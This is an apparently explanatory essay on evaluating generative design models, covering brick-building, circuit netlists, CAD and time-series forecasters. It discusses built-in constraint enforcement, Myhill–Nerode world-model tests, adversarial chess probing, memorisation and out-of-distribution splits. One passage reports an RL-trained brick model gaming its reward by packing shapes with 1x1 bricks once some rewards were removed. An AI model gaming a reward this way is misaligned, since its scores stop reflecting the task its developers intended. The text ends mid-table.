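Pun and colleagues collected more than 47,000 brick structures, every one of them stable. They set aside 10% for evaluation and used the rest to train their model, BrickGPT. During generation, their software rejects any brick that is not in the library, lies outside the workspace or overlaps another brick, and has the model draw again. When the design is complete, the software runs the force analysis. If the structure is unstable, it deletes the first failing brick and everything after it, and the model continues from there. They tested 250 prompts with these aids on and off:

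| Enforcement | Valid | Stable | Similarity to the reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.8% | 0.888 |
| Rejecting bad bricks | 100% | 24.0% | 0.882 |
| Rejecting bad bricks and deleting unstable ones | 100% | 98.8% | 0.880 |

"Valid" means that every brick passes the three rejection rules. A program that proposed bricks at random and rejected the bad ones could also reach 100%, so that figure isn't evidence of learning. The first row describes the model on its own. After training only on stable structures, it built a stable one about one time in eight. Similarity, calculated only for valid structures, barely changed and if anything was highest with no enforcement.

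Ni, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BrickAnything*, found a similar pattern with a different brick model and 500 difficult target shapes. Without enforcement or further training for stability, 68.6% of the model's structures were valid and 60.6% were stable, compared with 100% and 83.4% for the full system. The version without these overlapped slightly better with the target (0.602 against 0.586), but they measured overlap only on stable structures, so the two averages cover different sets of shapes.

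An architecture can enforce a rule less visibly. The decoder in Hou and colleagues' system assigns each edge to the two faces with the highest scores, so every edge gets two faces whatever the model has learned, though they may be the wrong two. When the researchers replaced the training objective that teaches this pairing, accuracy on edge-face connections fell from 97.5% to 90.4%, but each edge still had two faces. AnalogToBi's decoder likewise uses a circuit grammar to restrict which tokens the model can choose.

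Repair steps cause the same problem. *TG-Diff* (2026) plans which faces of a solid should touch, generates the faces, and assembles them according to the plan. Any part it successfully assembles must agree with the plan, so the paper also reports agreement before assembly, which was 94.4%.

Enforcing rules during training, by contrast, changes the model. In *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate stable structures. It matched the target shapes well, with an overlap of 0.813, but its collision-free rate was 0.00. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software scored the model's structures for collisions, connection, interlocking and shape, and training made high-scoring choices more likely. Afterwards, 99% of its structures were free of collisions, with no checks during generation.

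That 99% shows that the model learned something, but training and testing used the same rule, so the model may have learned only to satisfy that check. It also exploited other gaps in the scoring. When Xu and colleagues removed the rewards for connection and interlocking, the model packed the target shapes with 1×1 bricks. The resulting structures had the best overlap of any version, 0.978, but almost no interlocking. Even with all the rewards, only 49% of the model's structures were fully connected.

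### The case for building the rules in

A manufacturer has little reason to care whether the model or the surrounding software makes a design valid. In *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, Banad and Sharif (2026) argue that generators for chip-making should be built so that their outputs always obey hard physical constraints. They point out that a mask (the template for printing a circuit pattern on silicon) that is 95% valid is scrap, while an image that is 95% photorealistic is still useful. Filtering out bad candidates afterwards uses up compute-heavy simulations and leaves the generator just as likely to repeat the mistake.

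Developers can also bring in physics before checking the finished design. Penalising violations during training discourages them but doesn't prevent them. A simulator can steer each step of generation by supplying gradients, which give the direction in which a small change would improve the design. One optical-device generator of this kind reportedly needed about a third as many simulations as leading optimisation methods. The strictest option is a representation that can only express legal designs. If wires must be wider than 20 nm, for example, the model can output any number u and the software can set the width to 20 + eᵘ nm.

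Their argument is persuasive for rules that engineers can state exactly, although it rests on a handful of demonstrations rather than a controlled comparison. The approach also has drawbacks. Most commercial chip simulators don't supply gradients. A built-in rule covers only what someone thought to include, which is one reason Banad and Sharif still want independent testing before production. Strict enforcement can also exclude good designs. Pun and colleagues chose not to test stability after every brick because many structures are unstable when half-built but stable once complete.

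Building the rules into a generator makes these checks less useful for diagnosing what it has learned. A generator that sets widths to 20 + eᵘ passes the minimum-width check before any training. Banad and Sharif call for benchmarks that report how many outputs pass an independent physics solver and how large the violations are. Those figures would help a buyer but would not distinguish what a generator had learned from what its developers had built in.

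### Running the check with enforcement off

To test the model itself, an examiner has to switch off every aid, including token blocking, resampling, repairs, and selection of the best of several attempts. The prompts and sampling settings should stay the same as in the run with these aids on. *AutoRegressive Generation with B-rep Holistic Token Sequence Representation* (2026) reports 87.6% validity for a CAD sequence model, and also shows that changing the cut-off for unlikely tokens increases validity but reduces variety, or the reverse. A developer could therefore raise the validity score by changing this setting, without further training.

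Random sampling sometimes picks a token to which the model assigned a low probability, which can make the model look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most likely token. In their benchmark, BrickGPT without its aids was free of collisions only 10% of the time, so random sampling doesn't explain its failures there.

If the software blocks forbidden tokens and the examiner can't turn that off, its logs may still be enough. Let mᵢ be the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at step i, before the block. For each generated design, multiply these values together:

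m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ

The average of this product over many designs estimates how often the model would have obeyed the rule unaided. If the model gives 99% of its probability to permitted tokens at each of 50 steps, the estimate is again about 60%, even though every design the software outputs is valid.

When a rule is built into the representation and cannot be removed, the examiner needs a control model that cannot have learned the rule. The simplest control has the same decoder but random weights. If its designs pass as often as the trained model's, the decoder alone can explain the result.

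## Searching for errors that ordinary samples miss

Even with every aid turned off, a violation rate covers only the designs a model happens to produce, and most of those resemble its training data. A model can produce thousands of such designs without breaking a rule and still fail on the first unusual one. To find these failures, a tester has to search for the situations that cause them.

### Legal steps from the wrong state

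At any point in a sequence, the state is everything about the past that affects which continuations are legal. A model can choose legal steps almost every time without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified game of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, though it has no record of the board.

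A model has provably captured all the rules if it is right about which tokens are legal after every possible sequence, but being right 99% of the time does not guarantee this.

The same problem can arise in circuits. Suppose every node must join at least two parts by the time a netlist ends, and consider this unfinished one:

```
V1 in 0 10
R1 in out 6k
R3 in 0 1k
```

Only the node `out` still needs a second connection. The same three lines in another order describe the same partial circuit, so they should allow the same continuations. If a model would end the netlist after one order but not the other, it is treating the two orders as different circuits.

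If the grounded end of R3 is moved to a new node, `x`, the circuit has three loose nodes, `0`, `out` and `x`. As before, another part may come next, but the end marker may not. A tester who looks only one step ahead therefore can't tell whether the model distinguishes the two circuits, but one who looks two steps ahead can. After the line `R2 out 0 4k`, the end marker is legal for the original circuit but not for the new one, because `x` is still loose.

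### Two tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, applies to finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them as each token arrives. It implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this. The compression test checks whether a model treats two sequences alike when they reach the same state, and the distinction test checks whether it tells them apart when they reach different states. Because a sequence model gives nearly every token some probability, they counted a continuation as accepted only if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

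The compression test uses a randomly chosen state and two different sequences that lead to it. It samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one sequence, then checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. The score, called compression precision, is the average pass rate.

For the distinction test, they pick two different states and a sequence leading to each. The boundary between the states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from state 1 but not from state 2. In the netlist example, it includes `R2 out 0 4k` followed by the end marker. The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after sequence 1 but not after sequence 2. There are two scores:

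Recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after sequence 1 and rejects after sequence 2

Precision = share of the model's boundary that is legal from state 1 and illegal from state 2

The random Connect Four player has a recall of 0 because it accepts the same continuations in every position. It would get a perfect compression score for the same reason, so a tester needs to measure both.

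### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence listed a start, a destination, compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. They compared three kinds of training data: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million shortest routes under simulated traffic, and 91 million random walks.

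| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model would have scored 100% on compression if the test had covered only the next turn.

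The models trained on shortest routes also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were.

The researchers then tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Random errors alone could not explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much cleaner map.

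The scores depend on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the random-walk model's compression precision to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11. None of the cut-offs tested gave a good score on everything.

Later models have done better on the same streets. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it reached a compression score of 0.65. When they also trained it to predict its own next internal state, the score rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under heavy detours rose from 85% to 95%.

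Training a model to treat sequences alike can also strengthen links that are absent from its training data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, which appeared in neither route, because C and D both lead to E.

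### An opponent that plays only legal moves

The Manhattan tests require a cut-off and a world that a finite automaton can describe. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid both by asking only whether a model is sound. A model is sound if, after every legal sequence that can still continue, the next step it chooses is legal:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s where W(s) is not empty

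A model is sound if, after every legal sequence s, its choice m(s) is in W(s), the set of legal next steps. Soundness doesn't require the model to be able to produce every legal sequence, and learning theory gives less reason to expect that ability than to expect soundness. A single legal sequence followed by an illegal choice disproves soundness.

They searched for such sequences in chess. An attacking program plays white and the model plays black. White's moves are always legal, so any breach of the rules is the model's. The strongest attack, the illegal move oracle, gives each legal white move a score:

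f(a) = the highest probability that the model gives to any illegal reply to move a

The attack then plays white's highest-scoring move. The model always chooses its most likely reply, so it breaks a rule once an illegal reply becomes more likely than every legal one. The attack looks only one reply ahead, but repeating it each move can lead the game into positions that the model handles badly.

For comparison, white also played by four simpler rules. It chose a random legal move, the one the model rated most likely, the one the model rated least likely, or the one after which a decoder attached to the model made the largest error about the board. The least-likely rule came from the Manhattan study.

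Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal chess games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Half the models learned by ordinary next-token prediction. The other half learned to spread their probability evenly over all the legal tokens, which teaches the rules more directly. Within each half, some models were also trained to report what was on every square.

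Each attack played 1,000 games against each model, starting from ten-move openings taken from that model's training data. For two of the next-token models, the table shows the share of games in which each model made an error.

| How white chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Model's most likely legal move | 17% | 29% |
| Random legal move | 67% | 11% |
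| Model's least likely legal move | 52% | about 7% |
| Largest error in the decoded board | 54% | about 6% |
| Illegal move oracle | 97% | about 39% |

On ordinary test games, the model trained on 10 million random games chose a legal move 99.86% of the time. The oracle still found an error in nearly every game. The oracle took about 29 seconds per game on one graphics processor, compared with about one second for random play.

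None of the 24 models was sound, nor were 24 more that used a different architecture, LLaMA. The oracle succeeded in 98% of games against the LLaMA random-games model.

The model trained on human games looks much more robust, but this depends on where the games start. When games started after 60 random legal moves (30 by each side), the oracle's success rate rose from about 39% to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the moves of a model trained on good play tend to lead back to familiar positions, which hides gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

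The success rates also combine different kinds of error. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the oracle forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games, and in another 50.2% the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Both break the rules, but they may have different causes. For random white moves, illegal moves account for only 9.3% of games and wrong endings for 16.4% in the published breakdown, which leaves most of the 67% unexplained. Game length may be part of the reason, since no training game was longer than 150 moves and many models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point, regardless of the position.

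Training on all the legal moves delayed errors more than it prevented them. With 10 million random games, the model trained this way lasted 81 moves on average against the oracle, compared with 52 for the next-token model, but the oracle still exposed an error 99% of the time. More data helped next-token models against random white moves, which exposed an error in 95% of games after training on 500,000 random games and in 67% after training on 10 million. Adding the task of reporting the board made little difference, which fits the authors' finding that the decoded board mostly plays no causal role in the choice of move.

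### What a found error proves

An error found this way proves that the model is not sound under the sampling rule used in the test. The result doesn't depend much on that rule. When the random-games model sampled from its four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the oracle still succeeded in 96% of games. But the success rate doesn't estimate how often a user would meet an error, because the attack creates games that a user might never play.

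A model with a known error may still have learned something useful about the domain. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the random-walk taxi model. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They could also recover which intersection came next for 89.2% of legal moves. When they edited the position signal to indicate a different intersection, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were there, so it was using this internal map to navigate.

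Most of the model's errors came from a weak signal for the taxi's position and interference from overlapping signals for other intersections. This happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. States meeting both conditions made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary held-out rides. In one test they made up 5.4% of the states and accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

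A model can get a low compression score even when its activations encode the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, so the model was failing on the long rides that followed the routes. Reinforcing the correct position signal throughout raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1, so a weak position signal may not fully explain the failures.

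The shortest-route model's activations, by contrast, identified only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, so its low compression score did go with a poor internal map. The behavioural tests alone could not distinguish these two cases. A high compression score can also mislead. Early in training, another taxi model scored 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets, because a model can pass the test by making the same wrong predictions after both routes.

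A search that finds no errors is weak evidence that a model is sound. Testing the human-games chess model with only the least-likely rule would have revealed errors in about 7% of games, far fewer than the oracle found.

### A proposal for netlists and CAD programs

Balogh and Jelasity tested their method only on chess. What follows is a proposal for how it could be adapted to engineering data.

For netlists, an attacking program and the model could take turns adding lines to a circuit. The attacker would add only legal lines, choosing the ones that make the model most likely to add an illegal line next. In the earlier example, it could connect R3 to the new node `x`. The attack would succeed if the model then added R2 and ended the netlist, leaving `x` connected only to R3.

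The main difficulty is deciding what counts as legal in an unfinished circuit. A loose node is fine until the netlist ends, but no later line can fix two ideal voltage sources of different values across the same two nodes. The checker should therefore reject a line only if no additions could make the circuit valid, and apply the full set of rules at the end marker. There are also far more possible lines than chess moves, since each part can have many values, so the attacker could score a random sample of perhaps 50 legal lines at each turn. To keep the results relevant, it could choose only from lines that an engineer might write.

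The compression test is easier to adapt. A tester can shuffle the lines of a partial netlist and compare which continuations the model accepts. If the model was trained on only one ordering convention, though, a failure may just reflect the unfamiliar order. *ARCS* would be fairer to test, because its developers shuffled the components during training.

In a CAD program, the state includes the solid built so far and any dimensions or sketches that later operations can use. Cutting a hole and then a separate slot gives the same solid as cutting them in the opposite order, so the same operations should be possible afterwards. An attacker could add valid operations that make a common next step impossible, such as cutting away a corner of a mounting plate just before the model usually rounds it. If the model still generated the rounding operation, the CAD software would report an error. Random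 additions and the model's own likely additions would serve as baselines, as they did in chess.

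## Telling new designs from copied ones

A copy of a working design is also valid, so a model can raise its validity score by copying even if it has learned nothing about the domain. To measure how much of the score comes from copying, an examiner has to decide what counts as a copy.

### Exact, renamed and near copies

An exact copy repeats a training sequence token for token. A program can find exact copies by looking up each output in the training set, but it will miss many designs that an engineer would recognise at once. Here is the voltage divider from the start, followed by another netlist:

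```
V1 in 0 10
R1 in out 6k
R2 out 0 4k
```

```
R7 0 n3 4k
V2 n1 0 10
R4 n3 n1 6k
```

The two texts describe the same circuit but have no line in common. The second uses new names, puts the lines in a different order, and reverses the ends of each resistor. Even with the source and node names fixed, this three-component circuit can be written in 14,400 ways, because there are 6 line orders, 4 ways to list the resistors' ends, and 600 ways to name the two resistors using R1 to R25.

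A test for graph isomorphism finds renamed copies. Software turns each circuit into a graph, with a node for every component and every connection point. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired so that all types and connections match. Here `in` pairs with `n1`, `out` with `n3`, R1 with R4, and so on. If the graph leaves out component values, a design counts as new only if its wiring is new, so all two-resistor dividers count as the same design.

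A small change defeats this test too. Replacing the 4 kΩ resistor with two 2 kΩ resistors in series leaves the output voltage unchanged, but the new graph is not isomorphic to the old one. Graph edit distance measures how close they are. It is the smallest number of nodes and connections that someone must add, delete or change to turn one graph into the other. Splitting the resistor takes six edits: delete one connection, add a resistor and a node, and add three connections. The distance from a generated design g to its nearest training design is

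d(g) = the smallest edit distance between g and any training design t

A distance of 0 means an exact or renamed copy, but there is no natural cut-off for a near copy. *Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure* (2026) counts nearly isomorphic graphs as memorised, but notes that some overlap arises without copying. Even a generator that draws every link independently will reproduce some links from the single network it was trained on if it matches that network's general structure. For circuits, a useful baseline would be the distance from held-out human designs to the training set. If generated designs are much closer to the training set than the held-out designs are, copying is the likely reason.

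### A novelty score of 99%, then 50%

To train AnalogGenie, Gao and colleagues collected 3,350 distinct circuit topologies (wiring without component values) from textbooks and other public sources. These cover 11 types of circuit, with up to 54 devices each. They used 90% of the topologies for training. The same wiring can be traced in many orders, so they turned those 3,015 circuits into 227,766 pin-by-pin sequences. The model has 11.8 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

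They counted a circuit as valid if a simulator could run it with default component sizes and found no floating or shorted nodes. By this test, 73.5% of the model's circuits were valid, or 93.2% after further training with human feedback. They reported that 98.9% of its circuits were different from every topology in their dataset before that training and 99% after, but they didn't explain how they compared topologies.

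A high novelty score can mean little, because a broken circuit is usually unlike anything in a textbook. When they trained on a single walk per circuit, 82.1% of the outputs were new, but only 1% were valid.

*AnalogToBi* later ran AnalogGenie's released code and tested for copies by graph isomorphism. Validity was 75.6%, close to the original figure, but novelty was only 50.4%. Exact copies made up 39.6% of the outputs, and about another 10% were copies that a sequence match would have missed. The public dataset has 2,165 circuits rather than 3,350, so the two novelty figures may not be strictly comparable.

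### Where the validity came from

AnalogToBi has 11.3 million parameters and nearly the same architecture. Its developers changed the training data, the tokens and the decoding, and measured the effect of each change. They counted a circuit as valid if software could convert it without errors into a netlist for SPICE, the standard kind of circuit simulator. This is one of the weaker checks, because a circuit can pass it without doing anything useful.

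The first change was to sort the circuits into 15 types, such as amplifiers and oscillators, and begin each sequence with a type label. The second was to randomly rename the devices in the training sequences, so that transistor NM1 might become NM7. Together with the different walks, the renaming produced 397,515 sequences.

AnalogToBi also replaces AnalogGenie's pin-by-pin tokens with separate tokens for devices, nets (connection points) and kinds of pin, so all transistors share the same "gate" token. The last change is the grammar that blocks illegal tokens during generation.

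In the table, "new" means not isomorphic to any training circuit. The last column is the share of outputs that were both new and valid, divided by the share that were new.

| Tokens | Additions | Valid | Exact copies | New | Valid among the new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnalogGenie's | none | 75.6% | 39.6% | 50.4% | 52% |
| AnalogGenie's | labels | 86.1% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 53% |
| AnalogGenie's | labels, renaming | 55.6% | 0% | 84.1% | 47% |
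| AnalogToBi's | none | 53.6% | 0% | 61.0% | 25% |
| AnalogToBi's | grammar | 61.8% | 0% | 57.3% | 35% |
| AnalogToBi's | labels | 55.6% | 3.8% | 57.3% | 24% |
| AnalogToBi's | labels, grammar | 97.8% | 1.4% | 74.6% | 97% |
| AnalogToBi's | labels, renaming, grammar | 97.8% | 0% | 92.1% | 98% |

Practically every copy is valid, because the training circuits were. Overall validity is therefore

V = C + (1 − C) · v

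where C is the share of copies, renamed ones included, and v is the validity of the new designs. For AnalogGenie, C is 0.496 and v is 0.516, which gives 0.756. About two thirds of its valid circuits were copies.

Adding labels raised validity by 10.5 points because the model copied more. C rose from 50% to 71%, while v, the share of new circuits that were valid, hardly moved. *AnalogToBi* suggests that splitting the data into types left fewer examples of each, which made memorising easier. Renaming then cut C to 16%, and validity fell to 55.6%. Most of that fall came from the loss of copies, since v dropped only from 53% to 47%.

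Renaming also shows why an exact-match rate of 0% is weak evidence that a model's designs are new. A renamed circuit can be written in so many ways that the model's output would rarely match the training set's version, even when it reproduces the wiring perfectly. After renaming, AnalogGenie's exact-match rate was 0%, but 16% of its outputs were still copies. With AnalogToBi's tokens and no additions, the exact-match rate was also 0%, but 39% of the outputs were copies. The paper interprets the low exact-match rate as evidence that its representation is less prone to memorisation. The isomorphism test supports a much smaller improvement than the exact-match rate suggests, from 50% copies to 39%.

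### What the grammar supplies

With the new tokens but no grammar, about a quarter of the new designs were valid, half the rate with AnalogGenie's tokens. With labels in place, adding the grammar raised overall validity from 55.6% to 97.8%.

The grammar enforces much of what the validity check tests. After a device token, the model can choose only a pin. Each pin can connect to only one net, and a resistor's two pins must connect to different nets. The model can end the sequence only at ground, and only after every required pin has a connection and every internal net joins at least two devices.

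The grammar doesn't guarantee a valid circuit, though. The model can still reach a dead end, which counts as invalid, or run out of its 1,024 tokens before completing a circuit. Without labels, the grammar raised validity by only 8.2 points. The model therefore still has to choose tokens that lead to a circuit it can finish, and the labels seem to help. The ablation has no control run with random weights. It also has no run with labels and renaming but no grammar, so the 42-point gain comes from the nearest available comparison.

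The final rise in novelty is better evidence of learning. Renaming raised novelty from 74.6% to 92.1% without reducing validity, and the grammar does not block copies. About 8% of the final model's outputs are still renamed copies.

It is harder to tell how many of the rest are near copies. The paper reports an average "minimum graph edit distance" of 226.8 for AnalogToBi and 209.5 for AnalogGenie. If these were distances to the nearest training circuit, the half of AnalogGenie's outputs that were copies would score 0, and the other half would have to average about 415 edits, which seems implausibly far for circuits of this size. "Minimum" may instead refer to the fewest edits that turn one circuit into another, which is the definition of edit distance, and the figure may be an average over the whole training set. In that case, it would be little help in identifying near copies.

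AnalogToBi generated 1,000 data converters, of which 96.5% were new and 99.6% were valid, although the dataset contains only two. A separate neural network classified 95.1% of the generated circuits as data converters, but it was trained on the same dataset and so had hardly any examples to learn from. The novelty score also doesn't show whether the 1,000 circuits differ from one another. *Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure* measures the overlap between a model's own outputs, which is high if the model keeps producing nearly the same graph.

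Some of the new circuits work in simulation. One amplifier had a gain of 56.8 decibels (about 700 times), and an oscillator ran at 4.27 GHz. The researchers picked promising candidates by hand, so these examples don't show what share of the outputs would work.

### Copying from the prompt

Checking outputs against the training set won't catch a model that copies from its prompt. Researchers have measured this best in forecasting. A time-series foundation model trains on many kinds of data and then forecasts an unfamiliar system from a stretch of its past, called the context, without retraining. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, asked whether such models do better than a program that only copies. Their program works as follows:

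1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Find the earlier run of D values closest to them, by Euclidean distance.
3. Copy everything that followed that run, and repeat it until the forecast is long enough.

For example, let D be 2 and let the context be 2.0, 5.1, 7.3, 4.4, 2.1, 5.0. The last two values are closest to the first two, so the forecast is 7.3, 4.4, 2.1, 5.0, followed by the same four values again.

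Zhang and Gilpin tested it on 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long such a difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows how long forecasts stayed accurate and their average error at one Lyapunov time, in standard deviations of the data.

| Method | Parameters | Accurate for (Lyapunov times) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
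| Parroting | none | 2.15 | 0.233 |
| Chronos | 200 million | 1.68 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM | 500 million | 1.07 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 200 million | 0.92 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 million | 0.79 | 0.491 |

Parroting also beat two other models, Moirai and DynaMix, in the main comparison, and it needed about a millionth of the computation Chronos did. On measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, its average error over 50 steps was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos, the next best. But Moirai and Time-MoE were slightly more accurate on a turbulent flow, and Chronos did better when the context was short.

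Chronos often parrots too. Like the planetary-orbit model, it predicts binned values as tokens. Zhang and Gilpin compare its behaviour to induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated passage as it continued before. Several other models failed differently, with forecasts that soon flattened towards the average.

Longer contexts make parroting more accurate, because a closer match is more likely to turn up. The error at the next step falls roughly as

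error ∝ L^(−1/d)

where L is the context length and d is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. When d is 2, a context four times as long halves the error. Steady improvement with more context is therefore no sign that a model is working out the system's laws.

According to Zhang and Gilpin, a model that can't beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. But beating it doesn't show that a model has learned the physics. One classical method doesn't contain the system's equations and simply fits a linear rule to the few past states nearest the current one. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) reports that the method's scaled error over ten steps was 0.01, compared with 0.19 for copying what followed the single nearest state.

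A test is more informative when copying from the context gives the wrong answer. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) includes such a test. On a regular wave, Chronos copied and did better than Chronos-Bolt. The researchers then made the wave grow and shrink. Near the end of the context, where the wave was shrinking, Chronos matched the latest values to an earlier stretch where the wave had been growing, and its forecast suffered. Chronos-Bolt relied on recent values and did much better. When the context left out the growing part, both models showed some ability to continue the decline, so Chronos can do more than copy.

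Drifting parameters cause similar trouble, because the best match may come from a time when the system behaved differently. In *Noise Titration* (2026), foundation models' errors on chaotic systems were one to two orders of magnitude larger than those of a forecaster called FERN, and the models did even worse when the parameters drifted or switched. The gap was much narrower on non-chaotic systems.

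### Why pure parroting cannot produce chaos

Hemmer and colleagues proved that a forecaster that only parrots can never generate chaotic motion. They studied the rule

next state = c′ + α · (z − c)

where z is the current state, c is the nearest state in the context, and c′ is the state that followed c. Setting α to 0 gives parroting, provided that each "state" is a run of the last D values.

When α is 0, every forecast state is one of the finitely many states in the context, and each of these always has the same successor. The forecast must therefore eventually return to a state it has already visited and repeat the same cycle from then on, whereas a chaotic system never settles into a cycle.

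Zhang and Gilpin had already acknowledged that their forecasts are periodic, and argued that a long enough piece of copied chaos has nearly the right statistics over any stretch that someone can measure. Both points are correct, so a tester who compares only such statistics could mistake copying for a model of the system. Starting the forecast from a state far from anything in the context exposes the difference. When Hemmer and colleagues did this with a model of a chemical reaction, the parroting forecast jumped straight onto the recorded path, while the real system would have approached it gradually.

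Chaotic output doesn't prove much either. If α is slightly above 1, small differences grow at every step, and the forecast can become chaotic. With α at 2 and a context of three numbers (−1, 1, −1), the rule is provably chaotic, though it contains no physical law. Across 54 test systems, the α that best reproduced long-term behaviour was typically about 1.01. Fitting α to minimise next-step error gave about 0.96, which keeps forecasts close to the recording. Generative sequence models are far more complex than this rule, but they also learn by predicting the next step, so they may be similarly biased towards copying.

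### When a copy is the right answer

A novelty score counts every copy as a failure, even though engineers have good reasons to reuse standard designs. AnalogToBi's highest share of copies, 22.6%, was among current mirrors, which reproduce a current from one branch of a circuit in another. An engineer who asks for a current mirror often wants the standard one.

Novelty also depends on how many designs are possible. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, only 12.7% of the circuits from LaMAGIC, a generator limited to four devices, were new. There are few sensible ways to wire four devices, so even a model that had learned the rules would keep producing known circuits. Conversely, a model could raise its novelty score just by splitting resistors in two.

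To find out whether a model recalls a standard circuit or can work it out, a developer could remove every copy of that circuit, including renamed and near copies, from the training set and retrain the model. If the retrained model still produces the circuit, it can't have copied the whole design from its training data. A novelty score based on the original training set would still count the circuit as a copy.

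## Testing on cases unlike the training data

Removing every copy of a circuit and retraining the model is one kind of out-of-distribution test, which uses cases that differ from the training data in a stated way. A tester has to choose the difference carefully, because a shortcut may work as well on some unfamiliar cases as it did in training.

### Why a random split tests little

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random tenth of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on that tenth. Every voltage divider in the firm's archive has resistances that add up to 10 kΩ, so every divider in the tenth does too, and the shortcut that assumes this total gives the right answer for all of them.

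A random split can expose a model that has only stored individual records, but it does so less reliably when the data contain near-duplicates. Engineers revise their designs, so an archive may hold twenty versions of one bracket. A random split that holds out 10% of the archive puts about two versions in the test set and leaves the other eighteen in training.

### Five kinds of unfamiliar case

| What changes | How to build the split | Example with the divider |
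|---|---|---|
| The combination of familiar parts | Keep every part in training but withhold some pairings | 2 kΩ with 3 kΩ, both common in the archive but never together |
| The range of a quantity | Withhold everything beyond a limit | 12 kΩ with 8 kΩ |
| The size or length of the system | Train on small systems and test on larger ones | A chain of five resistors |
| The family of designs | Withhold every design of one type | A bridge circuit, which compares two dividers |
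| The law or boundary condition | Keep the parts and change what surrounds them | A load that draws current from the output |

If a test case differs from the training data in several of these ways at once, a failure is hard to interpret. If the test changes a law or boundary condition, the input also has to reveal the change, because no model can predict the effect of a load that isn't included in its input.

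A tester can group similar designs before splitting the data, so that near-duplicates don't end up in both the training and test sets. Software measures the distance between every pair of designs, for example by graph edit distance, and links any two that are closer than a chosen limit. Each linked group then goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set.

Testing on a different dataset doesn't guarantee separation from the training data either. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on a collection of about 140,000 CAD entries. Its developers tested it on Fusion 360, a separate collection of human designs, rather than on DeepCAD, because their training collection contains the DeepCAD parts. Both collections come from the online CAD service Onshape. *CADReasoner* (2026) separates the sources further by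 training on about a million software-generated programs and testing on parts that people designed. This keeps copies of training files out of the test set, though a simple part such as a plain washer could still appear in both.

### What to compare the score with

Suppose a tester builds dividers whose resistances add up to 20 kΩ. The shortcut divides by 10 kΩ where it should divide by 20 kΩ, so it gives twice the correct voltage every time, although it was perfect in training. To interpret the model's score on these dividers, the tester needs its score on familiar ones, the score of a program that copies the nearest archived record, and the score of an oracle, a program that knows the law. With a 10 V supply, the predictions are:

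| R1 | R2 | Oracle | Shortcut | Nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
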